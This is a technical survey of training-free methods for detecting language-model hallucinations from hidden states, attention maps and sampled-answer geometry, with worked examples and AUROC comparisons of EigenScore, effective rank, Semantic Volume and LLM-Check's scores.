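# Detecting language model hallucinations from the geometry of hidden states and attention maps, without training

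## Background: hidden states, attention maps and how detectors are scored

Hallucination detection is the task of deciding whether a text from a large language model (LLM) contains false or unsupported claims. The usual methods take a lot of labor or computation. Some check every claim against a database, some train a classifier on thousands of answers that people have marked as right or wrong, and some have the model answer the same question ten times and check whether the answers agree. A smaller group of methods, most of them published since 2024, avoids part of this work. Each applies a fixed formula to the vectors and matrices that the model computes while processing an answer, and flags the answer if the resulting number is too high or too low.

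### What counts as a hallucination

*Large Language Models Hallucination* (Alansari and Luqman, 2025) defines hallucination as fluent text that is either factually wrong or unsupported by outside evidence. If a model names Charles Dickens as the author of *Pride and Prejudice*, the answer is factually wrong. If a model is summarizing a text that doesn't say when the novel was finished, and it adds that Jane Austen completed the manuscript in 1797, the addition also counts as a hallucination. The date may well be true, but the text doesn't support it.

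Much of the experimental work concerns short factual questions with no source text, where the definition of hallucination is cruder. *Hallucination Detection in LLMs Using Spectral Features of Attention Maps* (Binkowski, Janiak and colleagues, 2025), for example, labels every incorrect answer a hallucination.

Wrong answers have different causes. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, focus on confabulations, which are wrong answers that are also arbitrary, meaning that another random seed could have produced a different answer. In their example, a model asked about the target of the drug sotorasib sometimes gives the correct protein variant, KRAS G12C, and sometimes G12D. By contrast, a model that has learned a common misconception from its training data gives the same wrong answer every time. A score that measures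 uncertainty therefore has a fair chance of detecting a confabulation but is unlikely to detect a misconception that the model repeats with confidence.

### Why read the internals

Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, give the example of a model that has just written that the sun orbits the Earth. A likely next sentence is that this is a misconception from the past. If the model had written that the Earth orbits the sun, the text would more likely move on to the other planets. To predict either continuation well, the model needs some internal trace of whether the last statement was true, which is the basic reason for looking inside it to detect hallucinations.

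Such a trace would not stop the model from writing the falsehood, because the model generates text one token at a time and cannot revise what it has already written. GPT-4, given the opening "Pluto is the smallest", called Pluto the smallest dwarf planet in the solar system. Pluto is the second largest, but the opening left few correct ways to finish the sentence.

Sriramanan, Bharti and colleagues also observe in *LLM-Check* that a model that hallucinates in one answer often gives the true version in another run. They infer that the model is sensitive to the difference between the true and hallucinated versions, and that its internals should show it. This hypothesis is plausible, but it is much weaker than the claim that any particular formula detects the difference.

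The probabilities that the model assigns to its own words are easier to obtain and carry some information. Azaria and Mitchell object that the probability of a sentence also depends heavily on its length and on how common its words are. In *Introspective Uncertainty Estimation for LLM-Based Code Generation*, Klassert (2026) similarly objects that a model can be highly confident in code that does the wrong thing.

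*D-Score* (2026), a paper on single-pass detection, defines its target as unsupported claims in which the model has low internal belief. This excludes confident errors, which makes the task easier but the result less useful to someone who wants to know whether the answer is true.

### From a sentence to matrices

A language model first splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. If each word is one token, the sentence "Oslo is in Norway" becomes four tokens. The model turns each token into a vector and passes the vectors through a stack of layers, each of which revises them. Llama-2-7B and OPT-6.7B, two open models common in these experiments, have 32 layers and vectors of 4,096 numbers.

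A **hidden state** is the vector for one token at one layer. The example sentence has four hidden states at each layer, which form a matrix H with 4,096 rows and 4 columns.

Each layer adds the outputs of attention and a feedforward network to each token's hidden state. The feedforward network processes every token separately, so only attention carries information from one token to another. A token can receive information only from itself and earlier tokens, so the last token, "Norway", is the only one that can receive information from all four. For this reason, many detectors use the last token's hidden state to represent the whole sentence.

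A layer contains several attention heads, which work in parallel, and each head has its own table of weights. That table is the **attention map**. With invented numbers, one head's map for the example might look like this:

| | Oslo | is | in | Norway |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Oslo** | 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **is** | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0 | 0 |
| **in** | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 |
| **Norway** | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

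In the bottom row, "Norway" gets half of its information from "Oslo", a fifth from itself, and the rest from the other tokens. Every row sums to 1. The matrix is lower-triangular, meaning that every entry above the diagonal is zero, because a token cannot receive information from later ones.

The model computes all this as it writes, so a program can save it during generation. The alternative is **teacher forcing**, which runs the finished prompt and answer through the model and records its internal state at each token, without letting it choose any words. This is quick because it takes a single pass, and the text may come from a different model. Sriramanan and colleagues use Llama-2-7B this way to score answers from GPT-4, whose internals they cannot see. They therefore measure Llama-2-7B's state as it reads the answer, which may not resemble GPT-4's state when it wrote it.

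### Area, volume and the log-determinant

Two arrows drawn from the same point form two sides of a parallelogram. Its area is largest when the arrows are at right angles, shrinks as they turn towards each other, and is zero when they point the same way.

The **Gram matrix** of a set of vectors holds all their inner products. For two vectors u and v it has u·u and v·v on the diagonal and u·v in the other two places. Its determinant is

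(u·u)(v·v) − (u·v)²

and this is exactly the squared area of the parallelogram. For two vectors of length 1 the determinant is 1 at an angle of 90 degrees, 0.75 at 60 degrees and 0.03 at 10 degrees. The **log-determinant** is the logarithm of that number: 0, −0.29 and −3.5 for the three angles. With more vectors the area becomes a volume. The four hidden states of "Oslo is in Norway" have a 4-by-4 Gram matrix, HᵀH, whose determinant is the squared four-dimensional volume that they span.

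Each eigenvalue of a Gram matrix measures the vectors' total squared extent along one of a set of perpendicular directions. For the two unit vectors 10 degrees apart, the eigenvalues are 1.985 and 0.015, so the vectors lie almost entirely along one shared direction. The determinant is the product of the eigenvalues, so the log-determinant is the sum of their logarithms. Here that is 0.69 − 4.19 = −3.5, which is largely determined by the small eigenvalue.

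The log-determinant depends on the lengths of the two vectors as well as the angle between them. Doubling both vectors multiplies the determinant by 16 and adds 2.77 to its logarithm without changing the angle.

The papers also use terms somewhat loosely. A covariance matrix is, up to a scaling factor, the Gram matrix of the data after subtracting a mean. Sriramanan and colleagues call HᵀH a covariance matrix although they don't subtract a mean.

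The eigenvalues of a lower-triangular attention map are its diagonal entries, and its determinant is their product. In the table above, the determinant is 1 × 0.3 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.012, its logarithm is −4.42, and the mean per token is −1.11. This mean depends only on how much weight each token places on itself. Because an attention map is not a Gram matrix, its determinant does not measure a volume spanned by hidden states.

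### Three families of detector

**Training-free scores** apply a fixed formula, which requires no labels, to hidden states or attention maps. They need access to the internals of either the model that wrote the text or a substitute that reads it by teacher forcing. Some scores need only a single pass, while others need several answers to the same question.

**Supervised probes** also read the model's internals, but they learn what to look for from labelled examples. Once trained, a probe needs only one answer to make a prediction. The standard probe is Azaria and Mitchell's **SAPLMA**, a small neural network that takes the hidden state of one token at one layer and outputs the probability that the statement is true. They trained it on true and false sentences about five topics and tested it on a sixth, with average accuracy between 71% and 83% depending on the language model. Later papers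 use the same method; for example, *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) takes the final token, tries six layers and reports the best.

**Sampling baselines** draw several answers to one question and measure how much they disagree. They need no labels, and many can be used on closed models because they don't need access to the model's internals. The best known is **semantic entropy**, which Lorenz Kuhn, Yarin Gal and Sebastian Farquhar introduced in *Semantic Uncertainty* (2023). The method groups answers that imply each other, so "Norway" and "It's in Norway" count as the same answer, and then computes the entropy over the groups. Its simplest form gives an entropy of 0 when ten answers all mean Norway, and 0.69 when five mean Norway and five mean Sweden.

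A sampling baseline's score depends more on the question than on the answer the user received. If a model sometimes answers Norway and sometimes Sweden, the entropy is the same for both answers. A single-pass score is computed from a single text, so it can differ between them.

Nearly every comparison also includes **perplexity**, which fits none of the three families because it uses only the probabilities that the model gave to the answer's tokens. It is the exponential of the average negative logarithm of these probabilities. Perplexity is 1 when every token has a probability of 1, and it rises as the probabilities fall. In the example, the four tokens have probabilities of 0.5, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.8, which give a perplexity of 1.33. *INSIDE* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2024) leaves out the exponential, which changes the numbers but not the ranking of the answers.

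Kang, Bakman and colleagues (2025) write in *Uncertainty Quantification for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* that supervised methods, which learn from labels, perform strongly, but label-free methods hold up better when the subject or dataset changes.

### AUROC

Detectors are usually scored by **AUROC** (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that a randomly chosen hallucinated answer scores higher than a randomly chosen correct one. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores.

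Suppose a detector gives three hallucinated answers the scores 8, 6 and 3, and three correct answers the scores 7, 2 and 1. There are nine ways to pair a hallucinated answer with a correct one. The 8 is higher than all three correct answers' scores, while the 6 and the 3 are each higher than two of them. The hallucinated answer therefore scores higher in seven of the nine pairs, which gives an AUROC of 0.78. A perfect detector has an AUROC of 1, and random guessing gives 0.5. A value well below 0.5 means that the score is informative but tends to be higher for correct answers. Reversing the sign of every score in the example would change the AUROC from 0.78 to 0.22.

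Papers report the score as either a fraction or a percentage. For comparison, Klassert's best probes, which are trained with labels, reach 0.90 when predicting whether generated code is correct.

AUROC can be computed without choosing a cut-off, but a user who wants to flag answers still has to choose the score above which to flag them. Computing AUROC also requires labelled answers, so even a method that never uses labels needs some to be evaluated this way.

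### Two questions behind the word "unsupervised"

The terms "unsupervised" and "training-free" may mean quite different things in different papers. Whether a detector uses labels at any step, including to choose its settings, is a separate issue from how many answers to a question it needs before it can score one.

Chen and colleagues propose EigenScore, which needs no labels but requires sampling ten answers to measure their spread. Sriramanan and colleagues propose two scores that each need only one answer. The Hidden Score is the mean log-determinant of the Gram matrix, and the Attention Score is the mean log-determinant of the attention maps. But their published results come from particular layers, which for the Attention Score are layer 21 in Llama-2-7B, 19 in Vicuna-7B and 23 in Llama-3-8B. A user with no labelled answers has no obvious way to find the right layer for a new model.

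*HaloScope* (Du, Xiao and Li, 2024) is the hardest method to categorise. It finds informative directions in a large pool of unlabelled answers, uses them to sort the pool, and trains a classifier on the sorted answers. But Du and colleagues also set aside 100 question-answer pairs to choose the layer, the number of directions and the cut-off. Kang and colleagues list the method as needing multiple samples, whereas Du and colleagues list it as needing one. The method uses a pool of answers to many different questions, but needs only one answer to each new question, which explains the difference.

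| Score | Do labels enter? | Answers needed per question |
|---|---|---|
| EigenScore | No | Several (10 in the paper) |
| Hidden Score | Not in the formula; they can enter through the choice of layer | One |
| Attention Score | Not in the formula; they can enter through the choice of layer | One |
| LapEigvals | Yes, to train a classifier | One |
| HaloScope | Yes, 100 validation pairs for the settings; the training answers are unlabelled | One, after a pool of answers to other questions |

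Binkowski and colleagues describe their method, LapEigvals, as supervised, although its name suggests a fixed formula. It computes the eigenvalues of a matrix derived from each attention map, then feeds them to a classifier trained on labels from another language model.

Their experiments also suggest how much labels can help. On answers from Llama-3.1-8B to TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, the original Attention Score, which sums the log-determinants of the attention maps, had an AUROC of 0.53, barely better than chance. When they instead trained a classifier on labelled answers to weight each head's log-determinant separately, the AUROC rose to 0.84.

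## Spread across several sampled answers

One way to measure a model's uncertainty is to ask it the same question several times and see how far apart the hidden states of its answers are. Chen and colleagues' EigenScore does this with a log-determinant, and three methods from 2025 use different vectors, a different formula or both. All four are sampling baselines, like semantic entropy, but they measure disagreement geometrically.

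### Calculating EigenScore

Chen and colleagues sample K = 10 answers at a temperature of 0.5, which raises the probability of the most likely tokens. They restrict each step to the five most likely tokens (top-k = 5) and to the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least 0.99 (top-p = 0.99).

For each answer, they take the last token's hidden state at the middle layer. The inner products between the ten hidden states, after a centering step explained below, form a 10-by-10 matrix Σ. They add 0.001 to each diagonal entry and average the logarithms of the eigenvalues:

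EigenScore = (1/K) log det(Σ + 0.001 I) = (1/K)(log λ₁ + … + log λ_K)

Here I is the identity matrix and the λs are the eigenvalues after the addition. A higher score means more spread, which the method treats as a sign of hallucination.

For example, if two answers have hidden states of length 1 and the centering is left out, the eigenvalues are 1 + c and 1 − c, plus 0.001 each, where c is the cosine of the angle between the states. At a cosine of 0.99, the eigenvalues are 1.991 and 0.011. Their natural logarithms are 0.69 and −4.51, and the score is the average, −1.91. At a cosine of 0.2, the eigenvalues are 1.201 and 0.801, and the score is −0.02.

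Without the added constant, two identical answers would make the determinant zero and its logarithm undefined. With a constant of 0.001, ten identical unit vectors give one eigenvalue of 10.001 and nine of 0.001, so the score is −5.99. This is the lowest possible score for ten unit vectors, and it depends only on the constant. If the constant were 0.000001, the minimum would be −12.2. The constant matters less for a model whose hidden states have larger norms, because it is smaller relative to their inner products.

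### What the printed examples show

Chen and colleagues print the sampled answers and eigenvalues for several questions they asked LLaMA-7B. In these examples, ten identical answers score −2.63, which fits the formula with base-10 logarithms. Natural logarithms would multiply every score by 2.30 without changing the ranking.

In these examples, the number of eigenvalues above 0.001 equals the number of differently worded answers. When asked where the body best absorbs iron, the model gave seven different wordings in ten tries, and seven eigenvalues were above 0.001. This happens because the same answer to the same prompt produces the same hidden state, so a repeat adds no new direction, while almost any change of wording adds one. For short answers, the score therefore depends heavily on how many distinct strings the model produced.

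As a result, the score can rank questions in the wrong order. Asked who said "have you no sense of decency", the model named Joseph Welch five times, Joseph McCarthy four times and Stalin once, and the score was −1.85. Asked when the Catholic Church stopped saying Mass in Latin, it gave 1969 nine times and 1965 once, but in six different wordings, and the score was −1.59. The second set was scored as more uncertain, although nearly all its answers agree. The cut-off of −1.74 that Chen and colleagues chose for these examples still happened to classify both answers correctly. The model's answer to the first question was correct, and its answer to the second, 1969, did not match the reference answer, "from 1967 onwards".

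Consistent errors are a more familiar problem. When asked which team had won the most Stanley Cups, the model answered "the detroit red wings" every time. The correct answer is the Montreal Canadiens, but the score was −2.63, the same as for a question that the model answered correctly ten times in identical words.

### What the centering leaves in

The published formula for the matrix is Σ = ZᵀJZ. The columns of Z are the hidden states, and J = I − 11ᵀ/d, where d is the number of coordinates in a hidden state and 1 is a column of d ones. Multiplying by J subtracts from each hidden state the average of its own coordinates, so (3, 1, 2) becomes (1, −1, 0). A covariance across answers would instead subtract the average of the ten hidden states. EigenScore doesn't, so whatever the ten answers have in common stays in the matrix.

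In the two-answer example, the eigenvalue 1 + c belongs to the direction that the answers share, and 1 − c to the direction in which they differ. Subtracting the mean answer would remove the shared part, but leaving it in does little harm to the score. When the cosine drops from 0.99 to 0.2, the logarithm of the shared eigenvalue falls by 0.51, while the logarithm of the other rises by 4.29. With ten answers, the shared part mostly affects one eigenvalue in ten. Not subtracting the mean matters more for the theory, since Chen and colleagues justify the score as a differential entropy, which depends on the covariance around the mean.

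### The 2024 results

Chen and colleagues tested EigenScore on LLaMA-7B, LLaMA-13B and OPT-6.7B, which are now several generations old. They used two datasets that supply a passage with each question, CoQA and SQuAD, and two that do not, Natural Questions and TriviaQA. They counted an answer as correct if its ROUGE-L score against the reference was above 0.5. ROUGE-L measures the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order. Some later studies use an LLM judge instead.

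The table gives AUROCs under that rule. Lexical similarity is the average ROUGE-L between pairs of sampled answers, so it uses the same samples as EigenScore but not the model's hidden states.

| Model | Score | CoQA | SQuAD | Natural Questions | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | Perplexity | 0.683 | 0.600 | 0.747 | 0.836 |
| | Lexical similarity | 0.778 | 0.764 | 0.759 | 0.840 |
| | EigenScore | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.771 | 0.829 |
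| LLaMA-13B | Perplexity | 0.662 | 0.617 | 0.734 | 0.845 |
| | Lexical similarity | 0.776 | 0.791 | 0.768 | 0.843 |
| | EigenScore | 0.804 | 0.839 | 0.781 | 0.830 |
| OPT-6.7B | Perplexity | 0.635 | 0.693 | 0.770 | 0.820 |
| | Lexical similarity | 0.740 | 0.740 | 0.743 | 0.797 |
| | EigenScore | 0.775 | 0.808 | 0.772 | 0.804 |

EigenScore does best on every dataset except TriviaQA, where most answers are one or two words long. There, perplexity does as well or better and needs only one answer. EigenScore's lead over lexical similarity is largest on SQuAD and only one to three points on Natural Questions. The EigenScore figures include feature clipping, which limits extreme values in the hidden states and adds about a point.

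The ablations cover the main settings:

- **Number of answers.** On Natural Questions with LLaMA-7B, the AUROC rises until K reaches about 15 and then levels off. Chen and colleagues recommend 20 as the best balance with cost, although their main results use 10.
- **Layer and token.** On CoQA, the first and last layers do much worse than the middle ones. The last token also beats an average over all tokens, but the averaged version came from the last layer, so this comparison changes two things at once.
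- **Temperature.** Performance drops sharply above a temperature of 1, while top-k makes little difference.
- **Labelling rule.** Raising the ROUGE-L threshold from 0.3 to 0.7 raises EigenScore's AUROC on CoQA from 0.764 to 0.835, with no change to the detector.

### Later implementations

Chen and colleagues also reported that EigenScore beat semantic entropy by 0.06 to 0.13 on CoQA, but they copied the semantic entropy figures from another paper. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) ran both methods themselves in *Revisiting Hallucination Detection with Effective Rank-Based Uncertainty*. They kept the last token, the middle layer and ten answers, and raised the temperature to 1.0. The two methods' AUROCs, averaged over four datasets, were between 0.75 and 0.78 and differed by at most 0.004 on each of three models. This comparison is better evidence than the original and suggests that EigenScore's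 advantage over semantic entropy is negligible.

Some implementations change EigenScore much more. *OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) compares 16 detectors on 17 datasets. Its version of EigenScore averages the hidden states of the answer's tokens, uses the last layer by default, and samples five answers at a temperature of 1.0. On question answering, this version's AUROC is 0.59 to 0.64 across four Llama and Qwen models. These results are not a fair test of the original method, because the last layer was a poor choice in Chen and colleagues' ablation. But the choice of layer cannot fully explain the low scores, because semantic entropy, which uses no hidden states, reaches only 0.59 to 0.66 in the same benchmark. Perplexity, which needs only one answer, reaches 0.67 to 0.76.

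EigenScore's performance also depends on how it treats the lengths of the hidden states. *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in LVLMs with Semantic Gaussian Processes* (Hoche, Bursuc and colleagues, 2025) tested two versions of EigenScore, mostly on models that answer questions about images. The version with the covariance matrix had a mean AUROC of 0.716, and a version with cosine similarities, which ignore length, had 0.746. On VizWiz, a set of questions that blind people asked about photographs, one small model's AUROC was 0.678 with the covariance matrix and 0.807 with cosine similarities. The cosine version is probably the better one to try first.

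### Semantic Volume

Li, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic Volume*, apply the log-determinant without any access to the model's internals. They pass each sampled answer through a separate embedding model, which turns a text into a vector, and scale every vector to length 1. They then use principal component analysis to keep only the d directions in which the vectors vary most. If Ṽ holds the shortened vectors as columns, the score is

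Semantic Volume = log det(ṼᵀṼ + 10⁻¹⁰ I)

The method needs only text, so it also works on closed models. It can be applied to questions as well as answers. For example, "Who played Spiderman?" could refer to several films, so a model should ask which one the user means. To detect such ambiguity, Li and colleagues have a language model write 20 expanded or reworded versions of a question and measure the volume they span. A large volume suggests that the question has several readings.

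The constant affects the scores more than its size suggests, because a log-determinant depends mainly on the smallest eigenvalues. For questions, Li and colleagues keep 10 dimensions for 20 vectors, so at least ten of the 20 eigenvalues are zero before they add the constant. This lowers every score by about 230, which doesn't affect the ranking. For answers, they keep 20 dimensions, and each exact repeat reduces one more eigenvalue to 10⁻¹⁰, which lowers the score by up to about 23 points. They call the constant negligible because it is tiny compared with the largest eigenvalue, but a better reason is that exact repeats were rare in their data.

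On TriviaQA answers from Llama-3.2-1B, Semantic Volume had an AUROC of 0.797, compared with 0.739 for semantic entropy and 0.733 for lexical similarity. On SQuAD, its AUROC was 0.688, compared with 0.649 for semantic entropy. These are clear gains, but the main comparisons don't include EigenScore, the most similar method.

The results on ambiguous questions are much weaker. On CLAMBER, a benchmark in which half the questions are ambiguous, the method classified 58.0% of questions correctly. Its F1 score, which combines the share of flagged questions that are ambiguous with the share of ambiguous questions that it flags, was 69.1. The method beat all the baselines, but flagging every question would give 50% accuracy and an F1 score of 66.7, so the volume of the rewritten questions is a poor guide to ambiguity in practice.

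### Effective rank

Wang and colleagues go back to hidden states and replace the log-determinant. They place the hidden states in a matrix and compute its singular values σ₁, σ₂ and so on, which are the square roots of the Gram matrix's eigenvalues. They then divide each by the total and take the exponential of the entropy:

pᵢ = σᵢ / (σ₁ + σ₂ + …), effective rank = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

The result is 1 when all the vectors are identical. Its maximum is the number of vectors, which it reaches when they have equal length and are at right angles to each other. For two unit vectors, it is 1.28 at a cosine of 0.99 and 1.99 at a cosine of 0.2. The formula needs no added constant, and doubling every hidden state doesn't change the result. Very small singular values contribute very little, whereas they can dominate EigenScore.

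Wang and colleagues interpret effective rank as the effective number of semantic categories among the answers. The printed examples from LLaMA-7B don't support taking that literally. Applied to those eigenvalues, with the constant removed, the formula gives 4.2 for the answers about the Latin Mass, which name two years, and 3.4 for the "sense of decency" answers, which name three people. Effective rank ranks the two questions in the same order as EigenScore, so different wordings of one answer still count as spread.

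Effective rank had the highest AUROC in 8 of 12 combinations of model and dataset, but its average lead over EigenScore was only 0.002 to 0.006, depending on the model. On Llama-2-7B, increasing the number of answers from 10 to 20 raised the AUROC of both methods by about 0.02, far more than the gap between them. Temperature had a larger effect still: on Mistral-7B, the best version of effective rank had an average AUROC of about 0.78 at temperatures of 0.5 and 1.0, 0.68 at 0.1 and 0.64 at 2.0. At 0.1, the answers probably vary too little to reveal much uncertainty.

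### Learning from the eigenvalues

A log-determinant and an effective rank each reduce the eigenvalues to one number by a fixed rule. Hoche and colleagues learn the rule from labelled examples. Their method, Semantic Gaussian Process Uncertainty (SGPU), samples 20 answers, embeds them with a small external model, scales the vectors to length 1 and computes the Gram matrix ΦᵀΦ. The eigenvalues, sorted from largest to smallest, form a vector λ. A Gaussian process classifier, which gives similar predictions for similar inputs and also estimates how sure it is of each, then computes

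P(correct | λ) = s(f(λ))

where f is the function that it learns and s squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1.

To explain why the eigenvalues should help, Hoche and colleagues imagine a perfect embedding model, in which two answers have a cosine of 1 if they mean the same and 0 otherwise. The nonzero eigenvalues are then exactly the sizes of the groups: if 12 answers mean one thing and 8 another, they are 12 and 8. The same idealization makes it possible to compare the fixed formulas, here for ten answers:

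| How the ten answers divide by meaning | EigenScore | Effective rank | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| All the same | −5.99 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Nine and one | −5.31 | 1.75 | 0.33 |
| Five and five | −5.20 | 2.00 | 0.69 |
| All different | 0.00 | 10.00 | 2.30 |

EigenScore is nearly the same when one sampled answer differs from the rest as when the answers split evenly into two groups, because it depends mostly on the number of groups. Semantic entropy is twice as high for the even split as for the single differing answer.

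Real embeddings fall short of this ideal. Hoche and colleagues had a model write ten paraphrases of one answer and five of another, so the two largest eigenvalues should have been 10 and 5. Averaged over 100 questions, the external embeddings gave 8.4 and 4.0. Hidden states from the best intermediate layer gave 11.7 and 1.9, which makes the two groups look much more like one. This gives good reason to doubt that a model's own hidden states are the best way to measure agreement in meaning.

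SGPU had a mean AUROC of 0.788, compared with 0.755 for semantic entropy, 0.761 for the supervised probe SAPLMA, and 0.716 and 0.746 for the two versions of EigenScore. It needs few labels. On VizWiz with one model, its AUROC was 0.848 with 100 labelled examples and 0.858 with the full training set. But a version trained on pooled data from several models and datasets had a mean AUROC of only 0.766, almost the same as the best label-free method in the comparison. Much of the gain therefore seems to come from labelled examples that match the model and the task.

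The classifier also cannot separate 20 identical correct answers from 20 identical wrong ones, because their eigenvalues are the same. It learns to predict whether most of the 20 answers are correct, which may differ from whether the answer the user receives is correct.

### The cost of the extra answers

Computing the geometric scores takes almost no time once the answers have been generated. Chen and colleagues measured 0.06 seconds for feature clipping and EigenScore together. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, EigenScore and effective rank each took 9.5 seconds per question, almost all of it spent generating the ten answers. Semantic entropy took 11.7 seconds because it needs a second model to compare the answers' meanings. The geometric scores avoid that comparison, but the user still has to wait for ten answers instead of one.

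Wang and colleagues also tried using only a single answer. On Llama-2-7B, they computed the effective rank of the answer's hidden states across every three consecutive layers and averaged the results. The value was close to 1.9 for nearly every answer, right or wrong, and the AUROC was about 0.57. They argue that within one answer, the randomness of choosing each token hides the effect of missing knowledge, which can be seen only when several answers diverge.

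## Log-determinants from a single pass

Each token in an answer has its own hidden state, so a single answer is enough to measure spread. Sriramanan and colleagues do this in LLM-Check, which runs a model once over a prompt and its answer and computes the Hidden Score and the Attention Score.

### The Hidden Score

At one layer, the hidden states of all m tokens form the columns of a matrix H. If σ₁ to σₘ are the singular values of H, the score is

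Hidden Score = (1/m) log det(HᵀH) = (2/m)(log σ₁ + … + log σₘ)

Suppose three tokens give singular values of 10, 4 and 0.5. The score is then two thirds of log 20, or 2.00. If the smallest value falls from 0.5 to 0.05, the score falls to 0.46, although the two main directions haven't changed. Doubling every hidden state adds 1.39 to the score, whatever the number of tokens.

Sriramanan and colleagues found no noticeable difference when they centered the matrix as EigenScore does. Subtracting the average token instead would make the m vectors sum to zero, so they would span no m-dimensional volume and the logarithm would be undefined without an added constant.

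The m tokens include both the prompt and the answer, and the log-determinant can be computed one token at a time. Each token adds the logarithm of the squared distance between its hidden state and the space spanned by the earlier hidden states. The Hidden Score is the average of these terms. Since a token receives no information from later tokens, the prompt's terms are the same for every answer to that prompt.

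If the prompt has 90 tokens and the answer has 10, the prompt supplies 90 of the 100 terms. A hallucination that raised every answer term by 1 would raise the score by only 0.1. A different prompt whose terms averaged 0.2 higher would raise it by 0.18 without any hallucination. Long prompts, such as those containing a news article, make this problem worse.

### The Attention Score

The Attention Score uses the fact that a triangular map's eigenvalues are its diagonal entries. The eigenvalues of a matrix A are the values of λ for which det(A − λI) = 0, and when A is triangular, that determinant is the product (a₁₁ − λ)(a₂₂ − λ) … (aₘₘ − λ). A program can therefore add up the logarithms of the diagonal entries without computing any eigenvalues. To get the score, *What do Geometric Hallucination Detection Metrics Actually Measure?* (2026) divides this sum by the number of tokens and averages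 it over the heads in a layer.

Suppose an attention map for three tokens has the rows (1), (0.7, 0.3) and (0.6, 0.2, 0.2), leaving out the zeros. The diagonal entries are 1, 0.3 and 0.2. The logarithm of their product, 0.06, is −2.81, which gives a mean of −0.94 per token. Changing the last row to (0.1, 0.7, 0.2) would leave this score unchanged, although the third token would then attend mostly to the second token instead of the first.

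Real scores are much lower than in this example. With Llama-2-7B, Sriramanan and colleagues found average scores between −5.12 and −4.94 on three groups of passages. A score of −5 corresponds to a typical self-attention weight of about 0.7%. They take the similar averages as a sign that the score is consistent across subjects, but it could still detect hallucinations better in some groups than in others.

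### Which direction signals a hallucination

In LLM-Check, a higher score signals a hallucination. Sriramanan and colleagues illustrate this with two versions of an article on a television program about a dinosaur called Big Al. The true version names the Discovery Channel as a partner, and the false one names the National Geographic Channel. The word "Channel" has a mean log self-attention of −6.70 in the true version and −5.84 in the false one. Since the word is the same, the difference must come from the text before it. The running total of the log weights over the whole article is also higher for the false version.

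Other work disagrees on the direction. *What do Geometric Hallucination Detection Metrics Actually Measure?* also associates hallucinations with higher Attention Scores, but *Auditing Meta-Cognitive Hallucinations in Reasoning Large Language Models* (2025) treats low values of both scores as the warning sign. It argues that strong self-attention means the model is building coherently on its previous inference, and that a high hidden-state score means a more complete and structured representation. Both interpretations sound plausible, so the direction has to be tested for each model and task.

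The same disagreement appears in software. LM-Polygraph, a library of uncertainty measures, has its own version of the Attention Score. According to *Source code for lm_polygraph.estimators.attention_score*, it returns the negative log-determinant as the uncertainty, so lower self-attention counts as more uncertain. It also sums over tokens instead of averaging, which gives longer texts higher uncertainty even when their average self-attention is the same. By default it uses the prompt and the answer, as LLM-Check does, but it can use only the generated tokens. A result labelled "Attention Score" may therefore rank answers quite differently from the original.

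### Results on human-annotated passages

The main experiment uses FAVA-Annotation, a set of model-written passages in which people marked the errors. Sriramanan and colleagues counted a passage as hallucinated if it contained any marked error, and selected 167 passages with errors and 167 without. They ran three models on the passages using teacher forcing.

The comparison includes perplexity and windowed entropy. Windowed entropy measures how evenly the model spreads probability over possible next tokens, averages this over short stretches of text, and keeps the highest average. It is meant to detect a brief error in a long passage. The table gives AUROCs.

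| Score | Llama-2-7B | Vicuna-7B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.532 | 0.540 | 0.532 |
| Windowed entropy | 0.569 | 0.552 | 0.569 |
| Hidden Score | 0.584 | 0.582 | 0.571 |
| Attention Score | 0.723 | 0.717 | 0.682 |

The Attention Score is clearly the best of the four. The Hidden Score is not much better than chance. Its AUROC is near 0.6, with a standard error of about 0.03 for 167 passages in each class, and the published figures are for the best of the 32 layers. The perplexity and entropy results for Llama-3-8B are identical to those for Llama-2-7B to 0.01 percentage points. Two different models are very unlikely to match this closely, so one set is probably a copying error.

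EigenScore, under the name INSIDE, had an AUROC of 0.590 with Llama-2-7B. This test was unfair to the method, which is meant for a model's own answers. Sriramanan and colleagues had GPT-3 write 20 additional answers to each prompt and measured their spread with Llama-2-7B.

They also trained classifiers on Llama-2-7B's hidden states, which reached only 0.558 at layer 20 and 0.565 at layer 30. They had just over 200 passages for training after setting aside about 100 for testing, so these low scores are weak evidence against supervised probes in general.

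A detector with an AUROC of 0.72 can also miss most hallucinations when false alarms are kept rare. If a user accepts false alarms on 5% of the correct passages, the Attention Score catches 15% of the hallucinated ones with Llama-2-7B and 25% with Vicuna-7B. The Hidden Score catches 10% to 12%, compared with 5% for random guessing.

Which score does better depends on the type of error. The Hidden Score did better on invented statements (0.805, against 0.752 for the Attention Score) and on wrong entities, such as an incorrect name or date (0.679 against 0.646). The Attention Score did better on wrong relations, subjective statements and unverifiable claims. These subsets are small, with 50 passages for wrong relations and 120 for invented statements, and the best layer differs between them. For unverifiable claims, the best Attention Score came from layer 5 instead of layer 20 or 21.

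For a second dataset of 1,908 sentences from biographies that GPT-3 wrote, Sriramanan and colleagues report the area under the precision-recall curve, which measures how well a score keeps correct sentences out of the group it flags. The Attention Score reached 0.800 with Llama-2-7B. The version of SelfCheckGPT that asks a model whether other sampled answers support each sentence reached 0.728. Random guessing would give 0.730 because 73% of the sentences are hallucinated, so the Attention Score is modestly better than chance and this version of SelfCheckGPT is no better.

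### Reading another model's text

When Llama-2-7B processes an answer from GPT-4 as a substitute for GPT-4 itself, GPT-4's uncertainty can affect the score only through the words in the answer. If GPT-4 correctly states an obscure fact that Llama-2-7B never learned, Llama-2-7B may have no internal information that distinguishes the fact from a fabrication.

Sriramanan and colleagues tested this approach on summaries of news articles from RAGTruth, a dataset in which people marked the parts the source text doesn't support. They ran Llama-2-7B on its own summaries and those of four other models.

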